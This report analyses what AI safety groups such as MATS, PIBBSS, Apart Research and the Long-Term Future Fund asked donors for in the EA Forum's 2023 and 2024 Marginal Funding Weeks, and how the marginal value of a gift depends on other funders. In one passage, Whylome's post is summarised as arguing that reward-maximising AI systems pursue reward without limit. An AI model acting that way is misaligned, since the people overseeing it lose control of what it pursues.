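# What AI safety organisations asked for in the EA Forum's Marginal Funding Weeks, 2023 and 2024

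## What Marginal Funding Week was and which AI safety groups took part

Marginal Funding Week is a yearly event on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) in which charities explain what they would do with more money. The Forum is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their donations and careers. CEA held the first Marginal Funding Week from 14 to 21 November 2023 and the second from 11 to 17 November 2024. AI safety groups, which work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, took part in both years, alongside many more groups that work on animal welfare or global health.

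Each week was part of a longer "giving season", a programme of donation-themed events that CEA staff run towards the end of the year. In the Forum's *plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023), staff hoped for better conversations about giving and for more money to reach underfunded projects. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to people and projects working on catastrophic risks, had earlier described the grants it would make with more money. Staff had heard that readers found this useful and donated because of it, and it served as a model for the marginal funding posts.

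The season also included the Donation Election, in which Forum users paid into a shared pot and voted on which charities should get the money. CEA matched roughly the first $5,000, and the top three charities split the pot in proportion to their votes. Marginal Funding Week came before the vote so that voters could see what each charity would do with the money.

### What the organisers asked

Organisations could write a full post or leave a short answer in a question thread. In 2023 the organisers asked for the project's name, the writer's role in it and a description of how it might use extra donations. They suggested but did not require a donation link, impact evaluations or cost-effectiveness estimates. Outsiders could also answer if they had an informed guess about a project's plans and said they were guessing.

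The 2024 request, *How would your project use extra funding?* (Tremlett, 2024), also invited any information that would help readers judge the value of a donation. For example, a charity that would hire an assistant could explain how much more productive its staff would become and how that would affect its output. In 2023, Alene had already given roughly this kind of answer for the animal-law charity Legal Impact for Chickens, saying that more money would pay for a first administrative employee and so free three lawyers for litigation.

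The organisers did not ask groups for their total budget, the amount they had already raised or the size of their reserves in either year. Some groups volunteered these figures, and others gave them only when a reader asked, though many readers did not.

### Marginal and average value

A marginal donation is a gift added to the money an organisation already expects. Donors judge its effect by comparing what happens with the gift to what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. An invented example shows why the gift's effect can differ so much from what a charity's average cost would suggest.

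Suppose a training programme spends $400,000 a year on core staff and an office, however many trainees it takes, plus $10,000 on each trainee. The $400,000 is its fixed costs, which it must pay before it can train anyone, and the $10,000 is its unit cost, the stated price of one more trainee. With 40 trainees, the programme spends $800,000, an average of $20,000 each. If other donors have already covered that $800,000, a further $10,000 pays for a 41st trainee. The marginal value of that gift is twice what the average suggests, since at $20,000 per trainee it would pay for only half a place.

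It can also be far lower. Suppose the programme has only $300,000. Its funding gap, the difference between the money its plan needs and the money it has or expects, is then $500,000, and a lone gift of $10,000 would not let it train anyone. The gift would instead lengthen the runway, which is how long the programme can keep operating on the money it has. The $300,000 covers the staff and office for nine months, and the gift adds about nine days. Whether those nine days are worth anything depends on what other donors do next.

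Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project wrote in the 2024 thread that grants already covered the charity's salaries and travel until the end of 2026, so new money would go to machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. Each machine cost $55,000 and each producer committed to stunning at least 120 million shrimp a year, so he estimated that new donations would help over 2,000 shrimp per dollar per year. Angelina Li, a reader, objected that the estimate should include overheads, since somebody has to pay them. Boddy replied that the estimate on the charity's website did include them, that he used the figure without overheads when asking for marginal gifts, and that the true figure was somewhere between the two.

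Boddy and Li both had a point, because they were answering different questions. Boddy's figure measures what an additional dollar does while the grants last, whereas Li's measures what all the donors together get for their money. Li's is safer for comparing charities when different funders pay their overheads.

### Who could stand in the Donation Election

In 2023 the organisers accepted as Donation Election candidates only projects featured by Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes donation pledges and runs a donation platform. Including projects from outside that platform would have been technically difficult. *Meet the candidates in the Forum’s Donation Election (2023)* (Lizka, 2023) describes 24 candidates, including the LTFF and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety research group. It also lists 14 other projects that had shared their funding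 needs but were not candidates, including the AI safety training programmes MATS and PIBBSS.

An organisation could therefore be a candidate in that year's election without disclosing its plans. MIRI was a candidate, although the Forum's list of participants' posts includes none from MIRI. Lizka summarised what donations to MIRI would fund as "More technical research and public outreach."

*Giving Season 2024 Announcement* (2024) required candidates in the Forum's Donation Election to publish a post or comment during Marginal Funding Week and to be registered charities in the United States or the United Kingdom. One reader called the registration rule "damaging and completely arbitrary" because many good projects have no charity of their own and work through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on a project's behalf. A member of the Forum team answered that projects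 with a US or UK sponsor would qualify, and that the rules would still admit many more projects than the year before. The team had moved the fund off Giving What We Can's platform to allow this, but kept the restriction to the two countries because paying charities elsewhere was more complicated and its operations staff had limited time.

The organisers counted 19 organisations that wrote posts in 2023 and 23 that left shorter comments, compared with 46 and 25 in 2024. They attribute most of the increase in posts to the new rule. The figure of 46 looks slightly too high, because the 46 entries for 2024 on the EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week* page include the question thread itself, a blogger's appeal on behalf of the Shrimp Welfare Project, and second entries for two grantmaking funds. That leaves at most 42 organisations. The 2023 figure matches the number of participants' posts on the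 EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week (Giving Season 2023)* page, so the number of organisations that wrote posts a little more than doubled.

CEA's *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025) scheduled a third week for 17 to 23 November. In *tobytrem's quick takes*, Tremlett planned a 2026 week starting on 16 November with no Donation Election, which removes the incentive the 2024 rule created.

### The AI safety participants

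AI safety has no agreed definition. In the table below, the term covers technical research, training for researchers and policy staff, public information, campaigning, and funds that support this work.

| Type of work | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | MATS, PIBBSS, CEEALAR | MATS, PIBBSS, Talos Network |
| Research | MIRI (as a candidate only) | Apart Research, Whylome |
| Public information | none | Existential Risk Observatory |
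| Advocacy | An individual campaigner in the United States | PauseAI US, The Midas Project |
| Grantmaking | LTFF | LTFF (after the week had ended) |

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, mostly in Berkeley, California. PIBBSS runs fellowships and supports researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature to learn about AI. It does both research and training, so it could be listed in either row. CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, offers subsidised lodging in England to people who are studying or starting projects. It is not strictly an AI safety organisation, but all three of the recent results it cited in 2023 were about people moving into AI safety work or setting up courses in it. Talos Network prepares people for careers in European AI policy.

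Apart Research runs short research competitions and supports the more promising teams through to publication. In Tremlett's thread, the Existential Risk Observatory said it informs the public and politicians about extinction risk from AI through articles, debates and policy papers. PauseAI US campaigns for an indefinite worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, and The Midas Project presses AI companies to change their safety policies.

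Several participants narrowly miss the definition of an AI safety group used for the table. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) builds forecasting and modelling software and hoped to apply it to AI safety, among other things. EA Poland included AI safety in a range of activities, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism movement in general. A looser definition would make the list perhaps 50% longer.

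Even so, AI safety groups were a minority at the event. In *Meet the candidates in the Forum’s Donation Election (2024)*, Tremlett (2024) listed 39 candidates by cause and warned that final eligibility checks might still remove a few. Of these, 25 came under animal welfare or global health and six under AI safety: MATS, Apart Research, PIBBSS, Whylome, The Midas Project and PauseAI. In 2023, 12 of the 24 candidates had come under animal welfare or global health.

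A place on the list also did not mean that anyone had vetted the work. Whylome, a small research nonprofit, asked for support in its post *Infinite Rewards, Finite Safety*. Whylome argued that AI systems built to maximise a reward will pursue it without limit, that animals do not behave this way, and that researchers should therefore look for a different kind of motivation to build into machines. One reader, who had found little about the team online, asked who would do the work, what their track record was, and how much money they wanted. Forum users can vote posts up or down, and Whylome was among the candidates even though its post had a score of minus five when the Forum's list was compiled.

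Some of the best-known AI safety organisations appear in neither year's lists of posts and candidates. They include METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities; the Center for AI Safety; the research group FAR AI; and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI was a candidate in 2023 but not in 2024. The event therefore covered only groups that chose to appeal to Forum readers, so a donor could not use it to survey the field.

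### Why small donors might matter

Forum readers give much less than foundations do, and what their gifts could change depends partly on where the rest of the money comes from. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, published a few weeks after the 2024 event, put the share of philanthropic AI safety money that came from a single source, Good Ventures, at more than half. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and at that time the grantmaker Open Philanthropy advised it on where to give. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had just advised on a grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large funder in the area.

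Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, which Todd grouped as many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high school students, organisations of the "rationality" community such as MIRI and Lightcone, and work on questions beyond alignment such as whether AI systems can be sentient. It was also not funding, or not fully funding, many think tanks outside the United States, and as a foundation it could not contribute to political campaigns. Todd guessed that many groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that in the SFF round they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups.

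He thought small donors were useful even where Good Ventures gave. An organisation that gets 80% of its income from one donor is at serious risk if that donor leaves, and gifts from others reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff and could easily miss new organisations needing less than $250,000, or grants needing a quick decision. A small donor could fund such a project first and let the large funder take over later.

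The numbers are one well-placed adviser's estimates, and the argument is weakened by the possibility that a large funder turned a project down because it was poor. Todd allowed for this, saying only that Open Philanthropy was not infallible and that some of what it rejected might still deserve money. His case is stronger where the refusal had nothing to do with quality, as with the legal bar on campaign contributions. It only partly supports the Marginal Funding Week participants. Of the six AI safety candidates in 2024, he suggested only MATS, and he thought that adding more places there probably brought diminishing returns.

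Todd expected the most pressing gaps to shrink within a couple of years as new donors arrived. Two years later, funding is still concentrated. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives in almost all cases at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. TNW, a technology news site, put Coefficient Giving's grants across all causes since 2014 at about $7 billion, overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

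But other funders are growing. SFF gave away about $34 million in its 2025 round, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of that, or roughly $29 million, went to AI work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, and that Macroscopic Ventures is planning to give $100 million in 2026. If they keep growing at that pace, Coefficient Giving will find it hard to maintain a tenfold lead unless its own AI grants rise just as quickly.

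## What training and research groups said a donation would buy

Most of the training and research groups gave the organisers prices. Training programmes gave the cost of a place for one more person, and research groups gave the cost of papers, surveys, events and conference trips. These figures are not directly comparable because the groups made different assumptions about what other donors would pay for.

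### The price of a place

In November 2023 MATS had money for about 50 scholars and 23 mentors in a programme starting in January 2024. It wanted to add 10 to 15 scholars at $21,000 each ($210,000 to $315,000 in total) and up to seven mentors from organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A year later Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, wrote in Tremlett's thread that each additional scholar in summer 2025 would cost $35,000. He did not say how many more scholars MATS could take, or why the cost of each had risen by two-thirds.

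PIBBSS asked in 2023 for money to take on more research affiliates, who get longer and more individual support than its summer fellows. Each extra affiliate cost $35,000 for six months. PIBBSS was about to choose its first four to six and wanted to make at least two more offers, so its immediate need was about $70,000. In 2024 it expected to spend donations on affiliates' salaries or on its three-month fellowship, at about $20,000 per extra fellow, based on the previous year's costs. It had about six months of runway and thought it could use $3 million or more over the next 18 months.

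PIBBSS also linked to its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. The prices there were higher, at $30,000 for an extra fellow and $50,000 for six months of an affiliate, though PIBBSS warned that both figures were approximate and might be too high. The appeal mentions January 2025, so PIBBSS may have revised it after writing in the thread. A donor with $60,000 would have expected to fund three fellows at the thread's price and two at the appeal's.

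In the 2023 thread, CEEALAR said running its whole building cost £12,500 ($15,500) a month for an average of 20 residents. It put the monthly cost per resident at £625 or $750, though at its own exchange rate the dollar figure should be $775. It had about three months of funding left, so a donation would have kept existing places open for longer rather than adding new ones.

Talos Network (2024) said $18,000 would fund a four-to-six-month placement at a think tank, and $60,000 a week-long policy summit in Brussels. It expected to run out of money in January 2025 and said it would have to consider pausing its work without significant new funding. It needed to raise most of a $2.9 million annual budget, which would pay for 35 to 40 fellows, a new type of fellowship and a new chief executive. The full budget comes to $73,000 to $83,000 per fellow, more than four times the price of a placement,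 so a donor giving $18,000 was relying on others to cover the rest.

### Why cost per month does not rank the programmes

A donor might try to compare these prices by dividing each by the number of months it covers. MATS's main programme lasts ten weeks, or about 2.3 months.

| Programme | Stated price | Period | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS scholar, 2023 | $21,000 | 10 weeks | about $9,100 |
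| MATS scholar, 2024 | $35,000 | 10 weeks | about $15,200 |
| PIBBSS affiliate, 2023 | $35,000 | 6 months | about $5,800 |
| PIBBSS fellow, 2024 | $20,000 | 3 months | about $6,700 |
| CEEALAR resident, 2023 | $15,500 for 20 people | 1 month | about $775 |

On these figures, one month at MATS in 2024 cost as much as 19 or 20 months at CEEALAR. That would be a poor reason to prefer CEEALAR, because the two charities offered different things. MATS provides mentors, seminars, research coaching, an office and housing in Berkeley. CEEALAR subsidises lodging and provides a place to work among like-minded people. It did not mention mentors or a stipend in its answer, and its residents may well have needed other money to live on.

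The organisations also accounted for staff time differently in their prices. CEEALAR divided all its running costs among its residents. PIBBSS already had the staff to look after more affiliates in 2023, so its $35,000 was mainly for salary and travel. Prices also depend on location. Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS's current name) offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing for its summer 2026 fellowship in London. PIBBSS (2026) offered $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight for a winter fellowship in Cape Town.

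MATS did not say whether its price included any of the extension of up to four months that its best-performing scholars can take. If the price covered the full extension for every scholar, the 2024 figure would drop from $15,200 a month, which is above PIBBSS's, to about $5,600, which is below it. This is an extreme assumption, since only some scholars continue.

Kidd, who gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, explained there why he thought the field needed both PIBBSS and MATS. In his view, about half the technical research MATS supports is applied, whereas PIBBSS mainly backs speculative basic research that might prove critical if AI is especially hard to control. PIBBSS also recruits more senior people, from mid-doctorate researchers to professors. Kidd thought that people who start new lines of research ideally need 12 to 24 months of development, far more than MATS's ten weeks. If he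 is right, the cost per month matters less than how many months a given kind of researcher needs.

A fair comparison would need a breakdown of each price, but only one group gave one. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on AI, animal welfare and global health, asked for $114,000 to train one more AI policy researcher: $69,000 for salary, $9,000 for tax and human-resources fees, $8,000 for benefits, $7,000 for travel and professional development, and $21,000 for added operations costs. If MATS and PIBBSS had given similar breakdowns, a donor could have excluded housing and stipends and compared the cost of the training itself.

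### Prices for projects

Apart Research listed four projects in 2024, with a total cost of $52,000 to $95,000. A better website and documentation would cost $7,000 to $25,000. Apart could send a second member of each research team to conferences for $20,000, at about $2,000 a person. Outreach to under-represented groups of researchers would cost $10,000 to $20,000, and extending existing research would cost $15,000 to $30,000. One extension would move Apart's tests of AI hacking abilities into Inspect, so that the UK's AI Safety Institute could use them permanently.

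Apart also quoted an average "direct cost" of around $3,000 to support a research fellow, and as little as $30 for a participant in one of its research competitions. Direct costs normally exclude the core staff who run the programme. Esben Kran, who wrote the answer, said Apart was raising money to run the whole lab in 2025 and 2026, but he did not say how much it needed or already had, so readers could not tell whether the lab had enough to keep running.

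Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimated that $35,000 would produce roughly two articles in leading media and ten supporting pieces, that an event cost around $20,000, and that $18,000 would pay for a paper on an international AI safety treaty. But he said that he could not cleanly separate media work from the rest, that the Observatory had about five months of funding left, and that new money would mostly let it carry on as before. His prices are therefore best read as a breakdown of existing costs. A further $18,000 would pay for an additional paper only once those costs were covered.

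Rethink Priorities had the longest list. Besides the policy researcher, its AI-related requests in 2023 were $40,000 to test which arguments about AI risk persuade which audiences, and $15,000 to write up a year spent trying to launch new projects on long-term risks, including what happened to 20 ideas. In 2024 it asked for $75,000 for surveys of attitudes to AI, $60,000 for a survey of whether the American public thinks AI systems could be sentient, and $20,000 for a report on whether any harm to AI systems is more likely during training or later use.

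The priced projects in Rethink Priorities' 2023 list, across all causes, add up to about $2.4 million using the lowest figure in each range. The organisation was seeking at least $110,000 from donors giving less than $100,000 each, and hoped for more from larger ones, so small donors could not have expected most of the projects to happen. The list described possible work, and the organisation said it preferred unrestricted gifts so that it could choose projects as it went along.

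### When the stated price holds

In 2024, PIBBSS said a donation would pay for a marginal fellow only if PIBBSS also raised the money for its fixed costs, which it was "fairly optimistic" about doing. Its Manifund appeal gave $20,000 as the cost of about one month of runway, so the same gift could pay for either a fellow or a month of PIBBSS's survival, depending on what other donors gave. That month would have had to run on far less than the smallest budget in the appeal, which was $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, for ten fellows and four technical staff.

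Ozzie Gooen asked for about $200,000 to cover the 2025 expenses of QURI, a forecasting-software group with a team of two, and said he would be enthusiastic about expanding. A reader called Jason was surprised that a two-person organisation still needed that much so late in the year, and asked for the total budget. Gooen replied that QURI had raised $62,000, from SFF, towards a budget of about $262,000. This meant it had less than a quarter of the money it needed six weeks before 2025 began. QURI also had a few months of reserves, and one donor was considering a grant that would help cover the gap.

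Jason concluded that a reader's donation might pay for anything from "keeping the lights on" to some expansion. Gooen agreed that QURI risked losing its current team and said he was not sure how to present the situation. He thought QURI could also make good use of one or two more staff.

The effect of a reader's $10,000 gift to QURI would have depended on the large donor. If the large donor then closed the gap, QURI could spend the gift on a contractor. If that donor declined, the gift would cover about two weeks of the planned budget. The large donor might also see a smaller gap and give $10,000 less, in which case the reader would in effect have funded whatever the large donor did with the money it saved. A single unit cost cannot describe all three outcomes, and Jason's question was more useful to donors than the original request.

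A charity can also offset a restricted gift by moving its own unrestricted money out of the project the donor chose and into another. When a reader raised this in 2024, Rethink Priorities replied that restricted gifts for its AI or animal welfare work would not change its other spending under its current plans, but that gifts to other areas might. It said it would raise an area's budget by the full amount of the gift if the donor was worried about this. It also warned that restricting a small donation to a project made little sense if the project needed much more money to go ahead.

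### Evidence of past results

The training groups mostly reported what people did after leaving. CEEALAR gave three examples from October 2023: a former data scientist who had won a place on an AI fellowship, two residents with a grant to launch AI safety bootcamps in the UK, and a physicist with a paper accepted at a conference. One of these four people had already left, and CEEALAR did not describe how its other residents were doing. MATS cited no results in its 2023 answer but linked to several evaluations in 2024. By late 2025 it reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety.

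Talos said in 2024 that most of its 66 graduates worked in AI governance. In its appeal a year later, it said that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had moved into relevant work, and cited a survey of AI safety employers that ranked it second among sources of AI policy talent. A reader asked whether its fellows do more to reduce extinction risk than the people the same employers would otherwise have hired. Neither the placement rate nor the ranking shows whether they do. Talos had nearly 1,000 applications for its spring 2025 cohort and room for perhaps 20 fellows, so it was choosing people who might have found policy jobs anyway.

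In 2023, one reader complained that PIBBSS's reflection on its work did not link to research results. PIBBSS later published a retrospective on its 2023 fellowship, admitting that it was late. The retrospective (Nora and Dusan, 2024) provided the evidence the reader had wanted. It listed what the 18 fellows had worked on, from a legal scheme for making AI developers liable for catastrophic risks to experiments on groups of language models inspired by army ants, and noted that one fellow had submitted no written work. The organisers believed that the programme had led more fellows to move into AI risk research than in 2022, but they gave no numbers. On the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS quoted a mentor's view that one project was "a 70th percentile paper" in its field.

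Research groups cited finished work. Apart counted 13 peer-reviewed papers since 2023, though it also listed six conference papers and nine workshop acceptances, which add up to 15 unless some papers appeared twice. The Observatory had published four articles in *TIME* and about 20 other media items in two years. Barten reported surveys in which 34% to 50% of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading one of the Observatory's articles, and said about half of this effect lasted. Each survey had about 50 respondents, so the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 13 or 14 percentage points. The surveys also measured only awareness, and Barten's argument depended on awareness leading to regulation.

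Gooen was the most candid about weak results. When another reader asked about users and successes, he said QURI's biggest success had been a model of the FTX Future Fund's grantmaking, which ended when the cryptocurrency company behind the fund collapsed. He thought the software would be a minor success of uncertain cost-effectiveness if judged as an ordinary web application. He valued it more as research into how people might make better estimates, though that value is harder for a donor to check.

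### What happened to the groups

MATS kept growing. In the 2025 thread, Howard and Tremlett's *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (2025), Kidd said it supported 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to reach 120, with an additional programme in autumn 2026. An extra fellow now cost $40,800, nearly double the 2023 price. He described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", so MATS was asking small donors to speed up an expansion that had a large backer.

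PIBBSS also got funding, at about the time its runway would have ended. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants made in April 2025, totalling $1,686,290. That is more than PIBBSS's smallest budget, but the grants were for the summer fellowship, not its affiliates. Kidd had already called his own $25,000 "not very counterfactual", given the size of PIBBSS's budget and its record. PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, keeping the old name for the fellowship. The organisation's first winter cohort, of about 20 researchers, was due to start in November 2026.

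CEEALAR outlasted its three months. PIBBSS's Manifund appeal, written about a year later, lists PIBBSS's operations director as a CEEALAR trustee. Rethink Priorities is still expanding. It said in a later Forum post that it would enlarge its animal welfare, global health and cause-comparison teams in 2027, partly to work on problems that advanced AI is creating.

Talos also survived, although the Manifund version of its appeal, Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, raised nothing. A year later, Talos Network projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and expected about 80% of it from previous donors. Most of its money had historically come from Coefficient Giving. It wanted €200,000 from new donors because government bodies in Europe can be reluctant to take on staff paid for by a single American funder. This is a better argument for small gifts than the earlier one, since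 a large funder cannot solve the problem by giving more. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026), published in July, records a further grant of $129,000.

Apart fared worst of these groups. In 2025 it launched an emergency appeal for $954,800, enough to keep eight staff for about a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a past donor asked how this had happened. Apart replied that the LTFF had turned down its application because the fund was short of money, and that Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart had hoped. It also listed several mistakes of its own, including expanding on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024.

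Apart added that it had no trouble finding money for specific research projects but lacked general funding for training and community work, for which it relied mostly on three funders. In its 2024 list, Apart had invited Forum readers to pay for extras, including research extensions, without mentioning this dependence. Readers who had known about it might have preferred to give towards core salaries.

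Apart Research survived but shrank, and by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff. Kran became chairman of the board and, according to Apart Research, served as interim chief executive while it looked for a replacement. By that November it was asking for roughly $5,000 per research fellow, up from $3,000 the year before. The new figure included support from the core team, which may explain much of the rise. Apart described it as an average from recent cohorts and said adding people to an existing cohort would cost significantly less.

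## Requests without a fixed price: grantmaking funds and political advocacy

MATS could say what one more scholar would cost because it knew what it would do with the money. A grantmaking fund cannot know this in advance because its spending depends on what people apply for. In the 2023 thread, one of the LTFF's managers said the value of another dollar depended on which applications arrived and how much other donors gave. His best guess was that new money would go to projects like those the fund had recently narrowly rejected. He gave four examples, changing details and merging applications to hide who had applied.

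| Cost | Project | What the managers thought |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | Nine months of research on what language models know, including building lie detectors for them | An earlier, smaller grant had gone fairly well |
| $50,000 | Six months applying theories of agency to existing AI models | Impressive theoretical record and a very strong reference |
| $5,000 | Three months of AI safety research for a physics graduate applying for PhDs | Very strong record, but doubts about whether the problem was tractable |
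| $25,000 | Four months of research on recovering from global disasters | Strong record, but disagreement about how much the area mattered |

### How a larger budget lowers the threshold

In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023), Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained how the fund decides. One manager investigates each application and scores it from -5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund approves the application if the average is above its funding threshold. The threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, but had risen to 2.9 because the fund was receiving more and better applications but less money.

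The threshold falls as the budget grows because the fund works down a ranked list. Suppose the threshold is 2.9 and the four projects in the table are next, with invented scores of 2.8 for the $5,000 project, 2.7 for the $45,000 one, 2.6 for the $50,000 one and 2.5 for the $25,000 one. An extra $50,000 pays for the first two and lowers the threshold to 2.7. Another $50,000 pays for the third, and a final $25,000 lowers the threshold to 2.5. If several strong applications then arrive, funding them uses up money and the threshold rises again, so the same gift would save better projects from rejection than it would have a month earlier.

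Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score, added up their costs starting with the highest-scoring, and wrote fictional grants based on the applications that each budget would newly cover.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund might add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not stated | $55,000 for a computer scientist to study how advanced models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
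| $5 million | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 for a project management workshop |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper the managers thought unimportant |

The fund had about $1 million in reserves and promised donations, so the next donations would have gone to projects in the $5 million row. It generally did not save money from one year to the next, so a windfall would have lowered its threshold for funding projects instead of extending its runway.

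One reader pointed out a flaw in how the authors had chosen the examples. They had picked grants at random within each group, so a $2,000 grant was as likely to be chosen as one for $169,000. The chance of selection should have been proportional to the grant's size, because a donor's dollar is much more likely to end up in the large grant. The point was accepted in a reply.

In principle, a score of zero meant that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that it did harm. In practice, one manager often gave low positive scores to grants he thought slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote him. The managers also scored less carefully when an application was clearly above or below the threshold. A donor can therefore use the scores to see roughly which projects would be funded next, but not to work out how much less good a dollar does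 at 2.5 than at 2.9.

### The Open Philanthropy match

Open Philanthropy had provided about 40% of the LTFF's money. While the fund tried to become more independent, Open Philanthropy stopped giving it direct grants and instead added $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. By the time of the 2023 thread, donors had given $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to claim the full match. The remaining $470,000 would bring in another $940,000.

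This mattered most to donors who thought the LTFF would spend money better than Open Philanthropy. But the manager who answered in the thread thought there was about a 60% chance that donors would fill the match anyway, in which case one more gift would not bring in any extra matching money.

He estimated a 40% chance that a $1 gift would move $2 from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF, or 80 cents on average. A donor who thought Open Philanthropy's other spending was worthless should therefore have valued the gift at $1.80. The value fell to $1, the same as without a match, for a donor who thought the two were equally good, and to 20 cents for one who thought Open Philanthropy's spending was twice as good. By January 2024 the match was probably no longer a reason to give to the LTFF. Tom (2024), in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, told donors that the Infrastructure Fund's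 own match was unlikely to be used without their help, "unlike LTFF".

### What the examples could not show

The LTFF followed its short answer in 2023 with a list of ten narrowly rejected projects costing between $7,000 and $130,000. The lie-detector project appeared again, at $50,000 instead of $45,000. The fund had said it altered details, so the discrepancy is not a mistake, but the figures are unreliable as unit costs. Parikh also warned that these were among the most promising rejections.

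A reader worried that the list would discourage people with similar projects from applying, and suggested also showing grants just above the threshold. The reply was that those grants looked much the same. A year later, on 29 November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which described nine projects it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The amounts ranged from $6,000 for weekend research on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. Two of the nine projects concerned biological risks.

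It did not say which of the nine had been successful. One reader wanted to know, and also asked whether the rejected ones would have been accepted if the applicants had asked for 10% to 25% less. The fund had answered a similar question in 2023, saying that it fairly regularly offered applicants less than they asked for, but that people with other options often found a 20% cut unattractive.

The biggest omission was what happened to the rejected applicants. If another funder paid for the lie detectors, or the researcher built them in the evenings, the LTFF's money would have changed much less than the example suggests. The fund could have reported this without naming anyone, for instance by saying how many narrowly rejected projects went ahead within a year. Readers also had to trust its descriptions of people they could not identify. The August 2023 examples are the most reliable in one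 respect, because they were based on randomly drawn applications.

Zhang's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, published on 3 December 2024, argued that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) filled gaps left by large funders. Most of those funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many had ties to AI companies. The LTFF could make small grants at any time of year and support researchers who might criticise those companies. More than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort applied to it. Zhang estimated that $1 million would fund about ten person-years of work, enough for five to ten people in training and two to five independent researchers, and thought the LTFF needed well over $1 million a year.

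One reader thought Open Philanthropy should ideally pay for most of the career grants, leaving the LTFF to fund what Open Philanthropy would not. Another suggested separate funds for each gap, so that donors could choose between them, but noted that this might change nothing, since the LTFF could offset restricted gifts by reallocating its other money.

Zhang said that his post was not a complete case for donating. It makes a reasonable argument for having such a fund, but a marginal donor needs to know what the fund would do with money beyond the first million dollars. In August 2023 the fund had been aiming for $5 million every six months. At that level, a gift would pay for the translation of a blog series rather than keep the only funder of its kind running.

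### A fund that did not need more money

The EA Infrastructure Fund said in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (25 November 2024) that more money would not change its immediate decisions. It had $3.3 million available and expected to grant $2.5 million in 2025, with an 80% chance that the total would be between $1 million and $4 million. It told donors that it needed money less than the Long-Term Future Fund did.

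A larger budget does not always lower a fund's threshold for making grants. The Infrastructure Fund had more money than it planned to spend, but it had set a higher threshold than in previous years and was unsure where the threshold should be. Extra donations would have gone into reserves unless the managers changed their minds or better applications arrived.

In 2023, the EA Infrastructure Fund's *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like* gave examples of grants the fund might make with up to $10 million over six months. Besceli later reported in *Marginal funding at EAIF* that the fund made 40 grants worth $1.4 million in all of 2024. A list of things a fund could support is therefore weak evidence that it is short of money, and donors should first ask how much money it has and how fast it is spending it.

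The EA Infrastructure Fund asked for donations again in May 2025, in *EAIF is now more funding constrained*. It had raised its funding threshold slightly but could still support strong applications. At the spending rate it had forecast in November, the $3.3 million would have lasted about 16 months.

### Why small gifts might suit political work

Political advocates had a different reason for seeking small donations. Holly Elmore, then campaigning on her own for a pause in AI development, argued in a post for the 2023 week that individuals could pay for work that foundations could not. Most effective altruist grantmakers are 501(c)(3) organisations, US charities whose donors can claim a tax deduction. The law limits their spending on lobbying, and many restrict their grants more than it requires. Groups classed as 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them.

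Elmore pointed out that many small donors save nothing from the tax deduction for charitable gifts. In 2023 a single American taxpayer could take a standard deduction of $13,850, and donations reduced their tax only if their itemised deductions exceeded that amount. Someone with no other itemised deductions who gave $2,000 would pay the same tax whether the money went to a charity or a campaigner. Large foundations did not have the same freedom to choose between the two, so Elmore thought small donors had an advantage in funding political work.

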